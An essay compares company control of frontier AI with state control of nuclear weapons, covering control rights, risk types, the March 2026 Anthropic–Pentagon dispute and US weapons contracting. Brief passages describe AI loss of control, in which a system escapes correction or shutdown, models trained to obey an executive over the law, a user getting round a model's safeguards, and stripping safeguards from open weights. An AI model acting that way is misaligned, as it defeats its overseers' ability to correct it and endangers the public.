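# Private control of frontier AI compared with the governance of nuclear weapons: which carries more risk?

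## What is being compared: who owns, builds, releases and uses each technology

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of private companies build and own these models, and until the summer of 2026 the companies decided for themselves who could use them. "Private" here means not owned by a state, so Google counts as private even though anyone can buy shares in its parent company. Both the makers of AI and its critics often compare it to nuclear weapons, which have belonged to states since the first one exploded in 1945. People disagree about whether the world would be safer if governments held frontier AI in a similar way. That dispute is about who holds a dangerous technology and what difference the holder makes, so ranking the two technologies by destructive power would not settle it.

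### Frontier models and their makers

An AI model of this kind is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which a computer combines with a user's request to work out a reply. Developers find these numbers through training, which adjusts them slightly, many times, using enormous amounts of data. Training a frontier model takes data centres full of specialized chips. Copying the finished weights takes only storage and a network connection, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

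The frontier moves, so a model that was on it a year ago may not be now. Some writers also include danger in the definition of a frontier model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), which reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, uses the term for highly capable models that could pose a severe risk to public safety. A definition based on capability alone is easier to apply, because tests can rank models by capability, while judgements of danger differ.

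In late 2026 three American companies own the best AI models: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT; and Google, whose AI division, Google DeepMind, makes Gemini. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on an index that combines many tests. A day later, its *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) put Google third with Gemini 4 Neon, the company's fourth model in seven weeks.

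The gaps between the leading companies' models are small, and the order changes quickly. On the research group Epoch AI's own index, eight points separate OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) from its GPT-5.5 (April 2026). In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that two models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, were tied for the lead at 169, with Google's best at 166. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) recorded 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in *The Epoch Brief*. Cotra observed in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that the three companies have stayed within a few months of one another for a couple of years. Such rankings cover only models that outsiders can test, and a company may have a stronger one that it has not released.

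Anyone may download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Chinese companies such as Moonshot, which makes Kimi, and Z.ai, which makes GLM, publish many of the strongest. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag by finding the day a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

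How far open models lag behind the leading closed ones depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, puts the average lag at four months for the first part of 2026, but at six to seven months for skill in attacking and defending computers. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with secret questions. One plausible reason is that developers, knowingly or not, train towards the public questions. On any of these figures, a rule that binds only the leading closed models provides a delay of months before anyone can download a comparable model.

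### How a state holds nuclear weapons

The US government owns the country's nuclear weapons, private contractors build them on its orders, and the armed forces keep them ready. Only the president may order their use. This rule goes back to August 1945, when President Truman learned that military leaders were planning to drop a third atomic bomb on Japan and told them to use no more without his explicit approval (Kos and Gibbons, *A Sobering Duty*, 2025). The National Security Council adopted the principle as policy in 1948, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that military advisers may counsel the president but must then transmit and carry out the order. The other nuclear-armed states also keep their weapons under state control.

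### Five control rights

"Control" covers at least five rights, which different parties can hold. Owning a technology means holding title to it, with the power to sell or keep it. Building it means designing and making it. Operating it means possessing it and keeping it running, for example by guarding a warhead, staffing a reactor or running a model on one's own servers. Releasing it means giving others access to it, whether by selling it, offering paid access over the internet or publishing the model's weights. Directing its use means deciding what it does and to whom.

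A privately owned power reactor makes a useful third case, because it is a nuclear technology that a state allows companies to own.

| Right | US nuclear weapons | Privately owned US power reactor | Frontier model with unpublished weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | The US government | A power company | The developer |
| Build | Contractors, on government orders | Private firms, with official permission | The developer, often in data centres that it rents |
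| Operate | The armed forces | A company with a licence that the regulator can withdraw | The developer, or a cloud company on agreed terms |
| Release | The government, which a treaty forbids to hand weapons to anyone | The makers, who need a government licence to export | The developer, with growing federal involvement since mid-2026 |
| Direct the use | The president alone | The operating company, within its licence | Customers, within rules that the developer sets |

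The government has delegated little about nuclear weapons beyond the work of building them. Reactors are privately owned, but officials must approve each stage. A frontier AI developer holds all or most of each of the first four rights and sets the terms for the fifth. Its right of release is now unsettled. A US executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release, as Cameron reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026). By October, Conner was describing the result as de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

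Two rows of the table do not show that publishing a model's weights differs in kind from giving away a warhead. A government that gave away a warhead would have one fewer, and could in principle get it back. A developer that publishes weights keeps its own copy but permanently gives up control of the model, because anyone with enough chips can then run it, pass it on and direct its use. Some developers attach a licence that restricts what downloaders may do, but they have no technical means of recalling a copy from someone who ignores it. Hatz, drawing on work on the control of AI chips, also reports that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

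The two technologies also differ in how they are used. Frontier models are general-purpose tools that customers direct throughout the day, at work and at home, whereas nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military equipment that a president normally chooses not to use. If a state claimed the same right over AI that it has over warheads, it would be supervising a lot of ordinary office work.

### Four risks and the pressure of a race

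Misuse by outsiders means harm done by people who have access to the technology but no part in running it. This risk hardly arises with nuclear weapons, since no outsider has access to them, but it is constant with AI models. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. A developer that runs its own model can watch for such requests and refuse them. Once the weights are public, whoever downloads them decides whether to keep any such filter.

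Theft and spread covers the ways the technology reaches parties its holder never meant to have it. Secrecy protects the technology only partly, even in wartime and under military guard. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Model weights are easier to steal than a warhead, because a thief needs only a copy and the owner may not notice the theft.

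Accidents are harms that nobody intended. For nuclear weapons, they include unplanned detonations and launches on a false alarm. The Congressional Research Service notes that one purpose of the American command system is to prevent accidental or unauthorized use. For AI, accidents include loss of control, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not choose and people can no longer correct it or shut it down. A warhead has no goals, so nuclear history offers little guidance on loss of control.

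The risk of abuse of power comes from whoever controls the technology. A president with sole authority to order a nuclear launch could do so for bad reasons. A company might train its models to obey its chief executive over the law. Cotra describes an extreme case in which police forces and armies come to depend on one company's AI and that AI is loyal to the company, which would in effect put the government in the hands of foreign agents. Reducing the other three risks does not reduce this one and may increase it, because a technology that is well guarded and works as intended is also more useful to whoever controls it.

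A race is a competition in which each developer gains by moving faster or spending less on safety than its rivals. This pressure can raise all four risks. Shorter testing lets more faults through, and hasty release leaves gaps in the filters against misuse. Strict security slows research, so a company in a hurry has a reason to relax it. The prospect of winning outright makes developers more tempted to abuse what they win. Governments race too, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for four decades. Most of the scholars Hatz reviewed call competition in AI as a whole a technology race rather than an arms race, because AI has so many civilian uses.

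### The alternatives

State-held nuclear warheads and company-held AI models differ in both the technology and who controls it. If nuclear weapons turned out to be riskier, the reason might be the weapons themselves and not state control. The comparison relevant to policy is between frontier AI controlled by companies and frontier AI controlled by others, such as states.

Three alternatives dominate the debate. In a single state project, the government builds the most capable models itself, as it built the bomb, or nationalizes the companies that do, taking them or their assets into state ownership. Under licensing, companies keep ownership but need official permission to build, operate or release a model, and officials can withdraw that permission. Under wide release, developers publish the weights of their best models, so nobody holds the technology exclusively. The situation in late 2026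 is mixed, with private owners making most decisions, the government beginning to intervene, and open-weight models a few months behind the most capable ones.

Each alternative reduces some risks and increases others. A state project could keep one set of weights behind military security and end the race between domestic companies. It would also give the strongest AI to an executive branch that already commands the army and the police, and foreign rivals could keep racing. Wide release would prevent any president or chief executive from monopolizing the technology, but nobody could withhold it from criminals. Licensing keeps power divided among several companies and puts a check on each, but their race continues unless the license conditions bind all of them. An official who can withhold permission for safety reasons can also withhold it to punish a critic.

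Cotra describes one such trade-off, which arises if AI systems begin to do AI research and speed it up enormously. A lead of a few months, harmless today, would then become a vast lead in capability, and rivals and the state might be unable to check the leading company. Keeping several companies level would help guard against abuse of power, but the tighter race would leave each of them less time to make its models do what people intend, making loss of control more likely. Cotra thinks there is "a good chance" of a runaway lead but gives no number. The argument depends on the speed-up being fast, so someone who expects slower progress has less reason to accept the trade-off.

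The four risks also can't be measured in a common unit. Two people could agree on how likely each risk is and still choose differently, because one most fears a stolen model and the other most fears a government that nobody can remove.

Nobody has compared the same technology over the same years under state control and under company control, so the evidence on which carries more risk is indirect. Philosophers and officials have argued from analogy. Historians have the record of nuclear weapons under state control, and regulators have the record of dangerous industries in private hands, but neither record involves a technology that can be copied as easily as AI. Economists and others have built mathematical models of races, but the results depend on their assumptions. The conduct of AI companies, and of the US government towards them in 2026, is the most direct evidence but covers the shortest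 time.

Hatz repeats two cautions from earlier scholars of the atomic age, that we cannot learn from history what would have happened otherwise and that the invention of nuclear weapons is a single case. A few years without a disaster are also weak evidence about an event that might happen once in a century, whether the record is a company's or a state's.

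## The argument that a technology this dangerous should not be in private hands, and the replies

Much of the case for taking frontier AI out of private hands rests on what its makers say about it. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg that selling advanced AI chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Leading AI scientists had earlier signed a letter that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as Klyman and Piliero recount in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024). Critics reply that people who believe this cannot expect to go on owning the technology. Their argument has three steps:

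1. Developers say that their models will rival nuclear weapons in power.
2. No state leaves a weapon of that power with a private owner.
3. So either the developers are wrong about the danger, or private ownership of frontier models is untenable.

Calling private ownership "untenable" could be a prediction that governments will not tolerate it for long, or a judgement that they should not. Neither claim shows that frontier AI would carry less risk under government control. That conclusion needs a further premise, which most versions of the argument leave out.

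### Three versions from March 2026

The argument became prominent after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government moved to shut the company out of defence work. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson bases the argument on power. He thinks international law matters only where somebody can enforce it, and that the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea because North Korea has nuclear weapons. If AI becomes as important as Amodei expects, Thompson argues, a company that owns it and dictates terms to the armed forces is building a power base to rival theirs, and no government would tolerate that. In his view, either Anthropic leaves decisions about use to Congress and the president, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei.

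According to TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026), a summary of an interview with him, Thompson presents this as a description of what states do, not an endorsement. He distinguishes it from the argument of Palmer Luckey, founder of the arms maker Anduril, that elected leaders rather than executives should control the military. The essay is less detached than that suggests, because Thompson also says in it that he would rather the US government hold such power than Amodei. But under his first outcome, Anthropic would still own, build and sell its models, and the government would take over only the right to direct their use. Someone could therefore accept all of Thompson's reasoning and still want frontier AI to stay privately owned.

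Noah Smith, an economics writer and personal friend of Amodei, argues in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* that a state needs a monopoly on force, because a government that a private militia can defeat can no longer make laws or protect anyone. American law reflects this by letting citizens own guns but not tanks with working main guns or nuclear bombs. Developers expect frontier AI to be at least as powerful as a nuclear bomb, so a company that demands full control of it is in effect asking to own one. Such a company must submit to the state or try to overthrow it, and Smith sees "no third option". He adds that having several such companies would not help, because the world would then have a handful of warlords instead of one emperor.

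Smith's essay also makes a separate argument about customers. AI agents can carry out long tasks on their own as well as give advice. He imagines an angry teenager who gets round Claude's safeguards and tells an agent to design a lethal virus and find a laboratory that will post him a sample. Smith asks why nobody needs a licence for such a tool. Part of his answer is that strict control would be expensive, as it would be for cars, but he suspects the main reason is that nobody has yet used an agent for mass killing. This worry is about public access, and it would be just as serious if a government department owned the model and sold access to it, so it supports licensing more than a change of owner.

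Torenberg (2026), in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, asks the reader to imagine being President Truman in mid-1945. A company that sells fast food and weapons has just tested an atomic bomb and has two more in stock. Its board dislikes the idea of bombing cities. It offers to stage a demonstration somewhere uninhabited, or to supply a bomb with a switch that disarms it over any populated area, while the company keeps its own arsenal and the ability to override the switch. Torenberg grants that the right response is not obvious and that eighty years without a nuclear catastrophe do not prove state control a success. But he argues that somebody will hold the weapon, so those who object to government control must say why another holder deserves it more. His employer, the venture capital firm a16z, invests in AI companies, so it has a stake in how governments treat them.

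The example assumes that the company has no competitors, that its product can only destroy, and that it keeps a private stock, all of which are disputed in the case of AI. In the real dispute, Anthropic's competitor OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the same day the government broke with Anthropic. A reader who thinks bombing Hiroshima was wrong might also side with the company in the example, since its condition would have spared the city.

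### Are the developers right about the danger?

Amodei's remark about North Korea concerned chips, and "a bit like" is a loose comparison. *The Adolescence of Technology* describes his fears in more detail. The AI he has in mind can use a computer in every way a remote worker can, work alone for days or weeks, and outdo the most capable people at each task. In passages that Smith quotes, Amodei worries that such a system would give a disturbed loner the expertise to make a biological weapon, expertise that only a few trained specialists have had until now. This worry is about what some customers might do with a general tool, which does not make the tool itself a weapon.

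Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark drew this distinction when the journalist Derek Thompson asked him, in *What Is Anthropic Thinking?* (2026), why private firms should build something they compare to nuclear weapons. Clark likened AI to a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once. He said the company's job is to work with the government to find the outputs that nobody should have and remove them. Anthropic had done this with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads, by testing its models' knowledge of nuclear technology. Clark explained how a private developer can cooperate with a state, but he gave no reason why the factory should be private, although Thompson asked for one twice.

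Some critics reject the first premise. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, found no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, wrote in mid-2025 that they were still unsure whether AI would help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction (*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, AI Frontiers). These judgements are now dated, at least on computer security, because a model anyone can download has built working attacks on a major web browser. Attacking a browser still does far less harm than destroying a city, and Ben Thompson himself says that current models plainly do not rival the US military. The premise is therefore a forecast, and its weight depends on how fast one expects AI to improve.

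Even if the forecast is doubtful, developers have to answer the argument, because it follows from their own warnings. When Anthropic said in April 2026 that its new model, Mythos, was too dangerous to release, Stratechery again put the argument conditionally, saying that there were reasons for scepticism but that, to the extent the company was right, deeper concerns followed. A developer can answer only by toning down its warnings or by showing that private ownership is compatible with danger on this scale.

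Dean Ball, the best-known opponent of the argument's conclusion, accepts that AI is dangerous but disputes what others infer from it. He is a former White House adviser and was the main staff author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In May 2026, he and a former adviser to a Democratic president wrote in the New York Times that AI "poses immediate risks to national security" (quoted in Currier, 2026, *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough*).

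### What states leave in private hands

The second premise is true of warheads. Whether it is also true of AI depends on whether AI is a weapon in the same sense, and Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, argues in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* that it is not. He writes that a nuclear bomb does one thing, while AI is closer to industrialization, a change to the whole economy. Industrialization also made chemical weapons and aerial bombing possible. By Thompson's logic, governments would have been entitled to requisition any factory and ruin any manufacturer who objected, but free societies instead banned or regulated particular weapons and uses. Patel would do the same with AI, outlawing destructive acts such as cyberattacks and government abuses such as mass surveillance.

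Patel's own list of industrial weapons includes the nuclear bomb, which states did take complete control of. So the history he appeals to supports leaving most factories in private hands and putting the worst weapons in the state's. With AI, it is hard to decide where to draw that line. Klyman and Piliero point out that a power reactor can run without the bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium that a weapon requires, so inspectors can tell a peaceful programme from a military one. An AI model has no equivalent boundary. A system that helps chemists design drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Bans on particular uses also work mainly by punishing people afterwards, which is more useful against fraud than against an epidemic.

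Patel also objects that the Pentagon could have bought from another company. He counts half a dozen competitors to Anthropic and argues that a government with that many suppliers has little excuse for overriding one company's property rights. He concedes that it would be unacceptable for a private company to be the only organization able to build robot armies and superhuman hackers, if it might use them to take over the world. But he expects many companies to compete at every level of the industry, and he describes this as his main disagreement with the other side.

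Smith's remark about warlords directly challenges this. If each of five companies could defeat the army, competition between them would not preserve the state. The two writers disagree about whether governments will remain more powerful than the companies. Patel, who is critical of government pressure, lists the ways Washington can apply it: it controls permits for the power plants that data centres need, enforces antitrust law, and has contracts with the firms that sell Anthropic its chips and computing. Companies that depend on the government in these ways are not yet rival sovereigns. Smith's argument relies on AI freeing them from that dependence, and would become much stronger if that happened.

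### Would the state be a safer owner?

Even if governments would refuse to leave frontier AI with private companies, that would only show what governments want, which has little to do with safety. In Thompson's own example, North Korea gained a great deal by acquiring nuclear weapons, but few people outside the country think this made the world safer.

Patel raises this objection against both Thompson and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote in 2024 that it would be insane for the US government to let a start-up develop superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Patel agrees that trusting private companies with this is crazy, but he sees no reason to think that the Pentagon or the White House would be better, because in his view "nobody is qualified".

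Ball offers the kind of reason that Torenberg demands. In an interview published by the Hoover Institution (2026), he said that private corporations do not have a monopoly on legitimate violence. A government that misuses AI can use police, prisons and an army to enforce its will, whereas a company has to find some other way to coerce people. This is a serious point about abuse of power, and Patel makes a similar one when he says that AI multiplies whatever authority its holder already has. However, it doesn't cover accidents or theft, and it would not hold for a company that could field its own robot army. Ball also ties his distrust to the present condition of American institutions, and says he might have felt differently in 1923.

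Ball's other argument is about property. In an essay that Smith quotes at length, Ball accepts that the military probably should not let a supplier restrict its operations, and that suppliers probably should not try. But he thinks the government should have cancelled the contract. By threatening Anthropic's existence, he argues, it told every investor that it would honour private property only until it wanted something. He calls the comparison of AI with nuclear weapons "quite poor", but grants that it is fair on the narrow matter of the contract. He also thinks Anthropic should have refused to sell to the military until Congress had written the company's two restrictions into law. By June he had joined OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in the position he defends.

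Defenders of state control answer that voters can remove a president but have no say over Amodei. Gruber (2026), a technology writer, reads Thompson's essay as a case against rule by corporations, although he reports that the journalist Nilay Patel read the same passage as "a full-throated case for fascism". Elections do give a government a claim to authority that no company has, but Dwarkesh Patel replies that an elected leader who wants to spy on citizens is still not entitled to a company's help. Ball answers that America's founders never meant voting to be the only limit on a president. Gruber himself remarks that Congress took no part in the affair, which left democratic control to the president and his appointees.

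The choice between company and state ownership also leaves out most of what governments normally do with dangerous industries. According to TBPN Digest's *Dean Ball* (2026), another interview summary, Ball has proposed overseeing AI companies much as banks are overseen. Officials would supervise the company as a whole instead of approving each product, and the government would have priority access to computing power in an emergency. *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reports that he is wary of who those officials would be, and is concerned that intelligence agencies could end up using classification as a cover for controlling access to frontier models.

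Patel distrusts even a purpose-built civilian regulator. He argues that terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "threats to national security" are so vague that officials could use them against a model that criticizes the president's tariffs or refuses to help with surveillance. He admits that some regulation is probably inevitable, that it could help companies slow down together, and that he does not know how to design it safely. His objection applies to licensing almost as much as to state ownership, so supporters of licensing need to answer it.

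### The analogy, property by property

AI resembles nuclear weapons in some ways and not in others, so arguments about whether the two are alike tend to stall. It is more useful to ask what each difference implies about who should hold the technology.

AI's generality is an argument for private control. Horowitz and Kahn note in their AI Frontiers article that even nuclear technology as a whole is narrow by comparison, supplying less than a tenth of the world's energy. Ball compares AI to the printing press and expects people to rely on it to learn and to express themselves. If they do, a state with exclusive control of AI would decide what it may tell them. But generality also makes private control harder to police because, as Klyman and Piliero explain, nobody can separate out the dangerous part and sell only the rest.

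The next difference is excludability, meaning how far anyone can control access to a thing. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are highly excludable because they are hard to make, no nuclear weapon works without one or the other, and, as Afina and Lewis note, inspectors can detect tiny traces of them. For AI, the nearest equivalent is the advanced chip. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the best ones, and it relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that this makes the AI supply chain easier for governments to control than nuclear supplies. Each type of sensitive equipment covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of states that coordinates nuclear export rules, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three.

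Horowitz and Kahn are unconvinced, because smugglers have moved large numbers of restricted chips into China, Chinese firms may in time learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips that a given model needs. Hatz, drawing on earlier work on controlling computing power, notes that chips are also harder to find than uranium because they give off no radiation. Even so, chip production is a real point of control for as long as only a handful of factories can do it. This supports the case for state oversight of who may train a frontier model, which a government can exercise without owning any developer.

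The risk of theft favours neither side of the argument, since a thief need only copy a model's finished weights. A military guard might protect them better than a company would, but Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the atomic bomb project that key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind, even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb.

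The biggest difference between the two technologies is public release, because the owners of frontier models make their money by selling access to the public. Among the millions of people who use the models are a few like Smith's angry teenager. This is a reason for the state to have a say over release, but a poor reason for it to own the models, since a government owner would also have to choose between withholding them, which would forgo most of their value, and releasing them, which would mean accepting some misuse. Withholding them would also remove the money that pays for the next model. Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that companies are building data centres at $100 billion apiece because they expect to sell to the whole world. Nobody would build them to serve a hundred approved customers. A state that wanted exclusive use would have to raise that money through taxes.

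The number of developers is, for now, an argument for private control. Klyman and Piliero cite a count showing that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two, so most of the expertise a state would need is outside government. Several companies can also check one another, and a customer who dislikes one developer's rules can go elsewhere. The drawback is that the companies race one another. If one company pulled far ahead, the advantage of having several would disappear and Patel's concession would apply.

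The speed of AI development makes exclusive control harder to keep, whoever holds it. Horowitz and Kahn observe that even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, so what matters is whether a state has one. AI's value is a matter of degree, and a model's advantage fades as soon as others match it. A government that seized the best model would have a second-rate one within months unless it could keep up the pace of development itself. That favours private builders, who have shown that they can keep up that pace. It also counts against any licensing process that takes longer than a model stays useful. Horowitz and Kahn allow for one exception, a superintelligence that gave its creator a lasting lead. AI would then resemble the bomb in the respect that matters most to Thompson and Smith.

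Together, the differences between frontier AI and nuclear weapons weaken the case for state ownership more than the case for state power over particular decisions. The arguments for giving a government control of chips and a say over model releases still hold, and it can have both without building or owning a model.

### Can the analogy be useful without close similarity?

Hatz thinks a list of differences misses much of the comparison's purpose. To find out how scholars use the comparison, Hatz searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science, a preprint server and the open web for English-language work that paired AI with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation". Hatz included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on nuclear experience, but left out those that didn't examine a nuclear case or theory and those that made no recommendations.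 Works found in reference lists brought the total to 43.

The works cover four areas. Some study the early years of nuclear technology, from the discovery of fission to the first attempts to govern it. Others study international security and strategy, or international institutions and agreements. A newer group studies domestic safety regulation, usually with nuclear power plants, aviation and medicines as models. These are largely industries in which an official body oversees private operators, so this group leans towards licensing. The closest thing to a case against private ownership comes from the early years. In 1946 American officials proposed giving an international organization a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities, and a few of the scholars have revived the idea for AI. It would take control from national governments as well as companies.

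Hatz finds three uses for the nuclear analogy that don't require the technologies to be closely alike. Nuclear strategy provides a vocabulary for discussing deterrence and stability. There are lessons in its failures and in policies that worked for uranium but would fail for software. The boldness of the early proposals also makes it easier to discuss equally ambitious ones today. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, and Hatz makes a fair case that critics overlook them. But they give little support to the argument that danger justifies state control, which requires AI to resemble nuclear weapons in the specific ways that make private ownership intolerable. Hatz's review also includes only works that derive recommendations from a nuclear case, so a larger share of its authors will find the comparison fruitful than in the wider debate.

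### Non-proliferation and open weights

Most plans to keep frontier AI in a few hands borrow from nuclear non-proliferation, the system of treaties, inspections and export rules that limits which countries can get the bomb. Horowitz and Kahn describe that system as an export cartel whose members share nuclear materials with countries that want energy and deny them to countries that want weapons. A cartel works only if its members control something outsiders cannot get elsewhere, and Horowitz and Kahn think AI has no such ingredient. They think export controls can delay a technology's spread but cannot prevent it.

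These critics favour alternatives that resemble ordinary regulation. Horowitz and Kahn point to the bodies that set standards for medicines, aviation and telecommunications. Afina and Lewis point to staged product launches with audits, as for new drugs. Klyman and Piliero would restrain behaviour where nobody can restrain the technology itself. Their precedent is the 2015 promise by the American and Chinese presidents not to steal intellectual property by hacking, which left both countries able to do so. These proposals all assume that many parties will have capable AI, and they don't depend on taking it away from companies.

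Open-weight models are the main reason to think that assumption is correct. They trail the best closed models by roughly three to ten months, depending on the test, so a government that took over Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tomorrow would have exclusive use of today's capabilities for less than a year. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards with a little extra training. Horowitz and Kahn add that many users do not need the very best model. If a slightly older one is good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, controlling the frontier would not affect most consequential uses.

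Patel shows in his Dwarkesh Podcast essay that this also means private ownership cannot protect people from the state. He supposes that an open model analyzes one frame every ten seconds from each of the 100 million surveillance cameras in the United States. At 1,000 tokens (the units of data that a model processes) per frame and ten cents per million tokens, this would cost about $30 billion a year. He expects the price to fall tenfold each year, to $300 million after two years. Even if all three leading companies refused to help, a government could do this with a downloaded model. Patel predicted in March 2026 that within twelve months anyone would be able to train a model as good as that month's best. By December the leading open-weight model had already passed every closed model that was publicly available in March. He concludes that only laws and political norms can prevent such surveillance,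 because a company's refusal only delays it.

A delay still helps against misuse by outsiders, because a few months in which only vetted users have a new capability may give software makers enough time to find and fix the flaws it can exploit. Nationalizing American developers would not make the delay permanent, because the United States would still have to forbid its own companies to publish weights and persuade China, where Kimi and GLM are developed, to do the same.

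In the same Stratechery essay, Ben Thompson argues that open models are safer than closed ones, the opposite of what his nuclear comparison suggests. He reasons that closed models would give their owners unimaginable power, that others will build rival models whatever the careful companies do, and that the best defence against AI is more AI. Nobody would say that nuclear weapons are safer when widely available, which suggests that he does not fully believe the premise he holds Amodei to. His claim about defence also depends on the kind of attack. A browser maker can send out a repair overnight, but a vaccine against a new virus takes months to develop and deliver, so wide release is easier to justify for software threats than for biological ones.

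## How the United States contracts for nuclear weapons

No state allows private ownership of nuclear weapons, but private organizations have done most of the work of making American ones. A chemical company built and ran the reactors that produced plutonium for the Manhattan Project, a university ran the laboratory that designed the bombs, and contractors still run the weapons sites. Their contracts test how far a government can rely on private skill while keeping the decisions for itself, and how well it supervises its contractors.

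### The wartime contractors

The army chose DuPont to build and run a plutonium production site at Hanford, Washington. The B Reactor Museum Association's *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* lists three reactors, a uranium fuel factory and two huge chemical plants to extract the plutonium, and describes DuPont as extremely reluctant to take the job. A first-hand account of the negotiations, quoted in Isegoria's blog post *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial*, gives the terms DuPont accepted. The company wanted no profit or patent rights, and the contract included a one-dollar fee only for legal reasons. The government took responsibility for the unusual hazards of the work, and President Roosevelt initialled a letter approving this. Critics had called DuPont a merchant of death over its profits from the First World War, which helps explain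 why it declined to profit from this contract.

Time's *How to Make a Buck* put the cost of Hanford at $350 million and reported that DuPont had only just received its $1 fee when it agreed to build a plant for the hydrogen bomb for another $1. The government again paid all the costs, including the salaries of DuPont's staff. The University of Chicago, which did the early reactor research, also had an indemnity, according to the Department of Energy's *Authority Review Metal Fabrication Contractor Sites*.

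The University of California ran Los Alamos, in New Mexico. It hired the staff and bought the supplies, while General Leslie Groves, the army officer who led the whole project, set the laboratory's purpose. Roosevelt also ordered officials to control the project through patents. According to the official history by the Manhattan District, the army's name for the project, officials added to every later contract a clause assigning inventions to the government, and renegotiated the earlier contracts.

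These arrangements gave contractors and their staff no say in whether to use the bomb. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues at the Chicago laboratory signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless the Japanese had seen detailed terms of surrender and refused them. Truman did not see the petition before the bombs fell.

### The state monopoly in law

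Congress made government ownership permanent with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act created the five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the army's plants and laboratories in 1947 and kept the contractors who ran them. A 1954 act let companies own power reactors under licence but left weapons with the government. The commission's weapons work later passed to the Department of Energy, and then to its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA).

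The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions governing atomic weapons* makes it illegal for anyone, inside or outside the United States, to develop, make, possess, transfer or use an atomic weapon, except as a neighbouring section allows. That section, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, lets the government produce weapons only with the president's express consent, which officials must obtain at least once a year. The president also directs how many weapons go to the armed forces. A contractor can therefore lawfully make a warhead part only while working for the government and within limits a president has recently approved.

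The monopoly also covers knowledge. The U.S. Code's *Inventions relating to atomic weapons, and filing of reports* bars patents on inventions that are useful solely in atomic weapons. Information about weapon design counts as Restricted Data, which is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it, until officials declassify it. A contractor therefore can't build a business on what it learns at a weapons laboratory.

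### One contract in detail: Los Alamos

Los Alamos still designs warheads and now also makes plutonium pits, the cores that begin a nuclear explosion. NNSA's *FY 2023 Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan* states that the US government owns the laboratory and that Triad National Security manages and operates it. The University of California, the Texas A&M University System and Battelle, a non-profit research organization, formed the company for this purpose. Under the current contract, NNSA's *Solicitation, Offer and Award*, the government had committed $32.1 billion by January 2026, including about $4.2 billion in the year to September 2025.

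NNSA decides what work the laboratory does. Its contracting officer, who administers the agreement, can give any part of the work to another company or to federal employees, and can order Triad to stop all work for 90 days. Triad may not perform government functions, such as awarding federal contracts.

The staff are Triad's employees, not civil servants, but the government decides which of them may see classified information. Work on weapons usually requires a Q clearance, the Department of Energy's highest. People in the most sensitive jobs also undergo regular medical and psychological checks. Triad must report any foreign ownership or influence. If it moves a senior manager out of a post within three years without permission, it can lose reimbursement for three years of that manager's salary and bonuses.

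Inspection starts with Triad's own system for finding and fixing faults. NNSA also keeps a field office at the laboratory and decides for itself how closely to inspect. The contract entitles NNSA's inspectors to complete access to facilities, information and staff. Any worker, federal or private, can stop a task that puts people in imminent danger.

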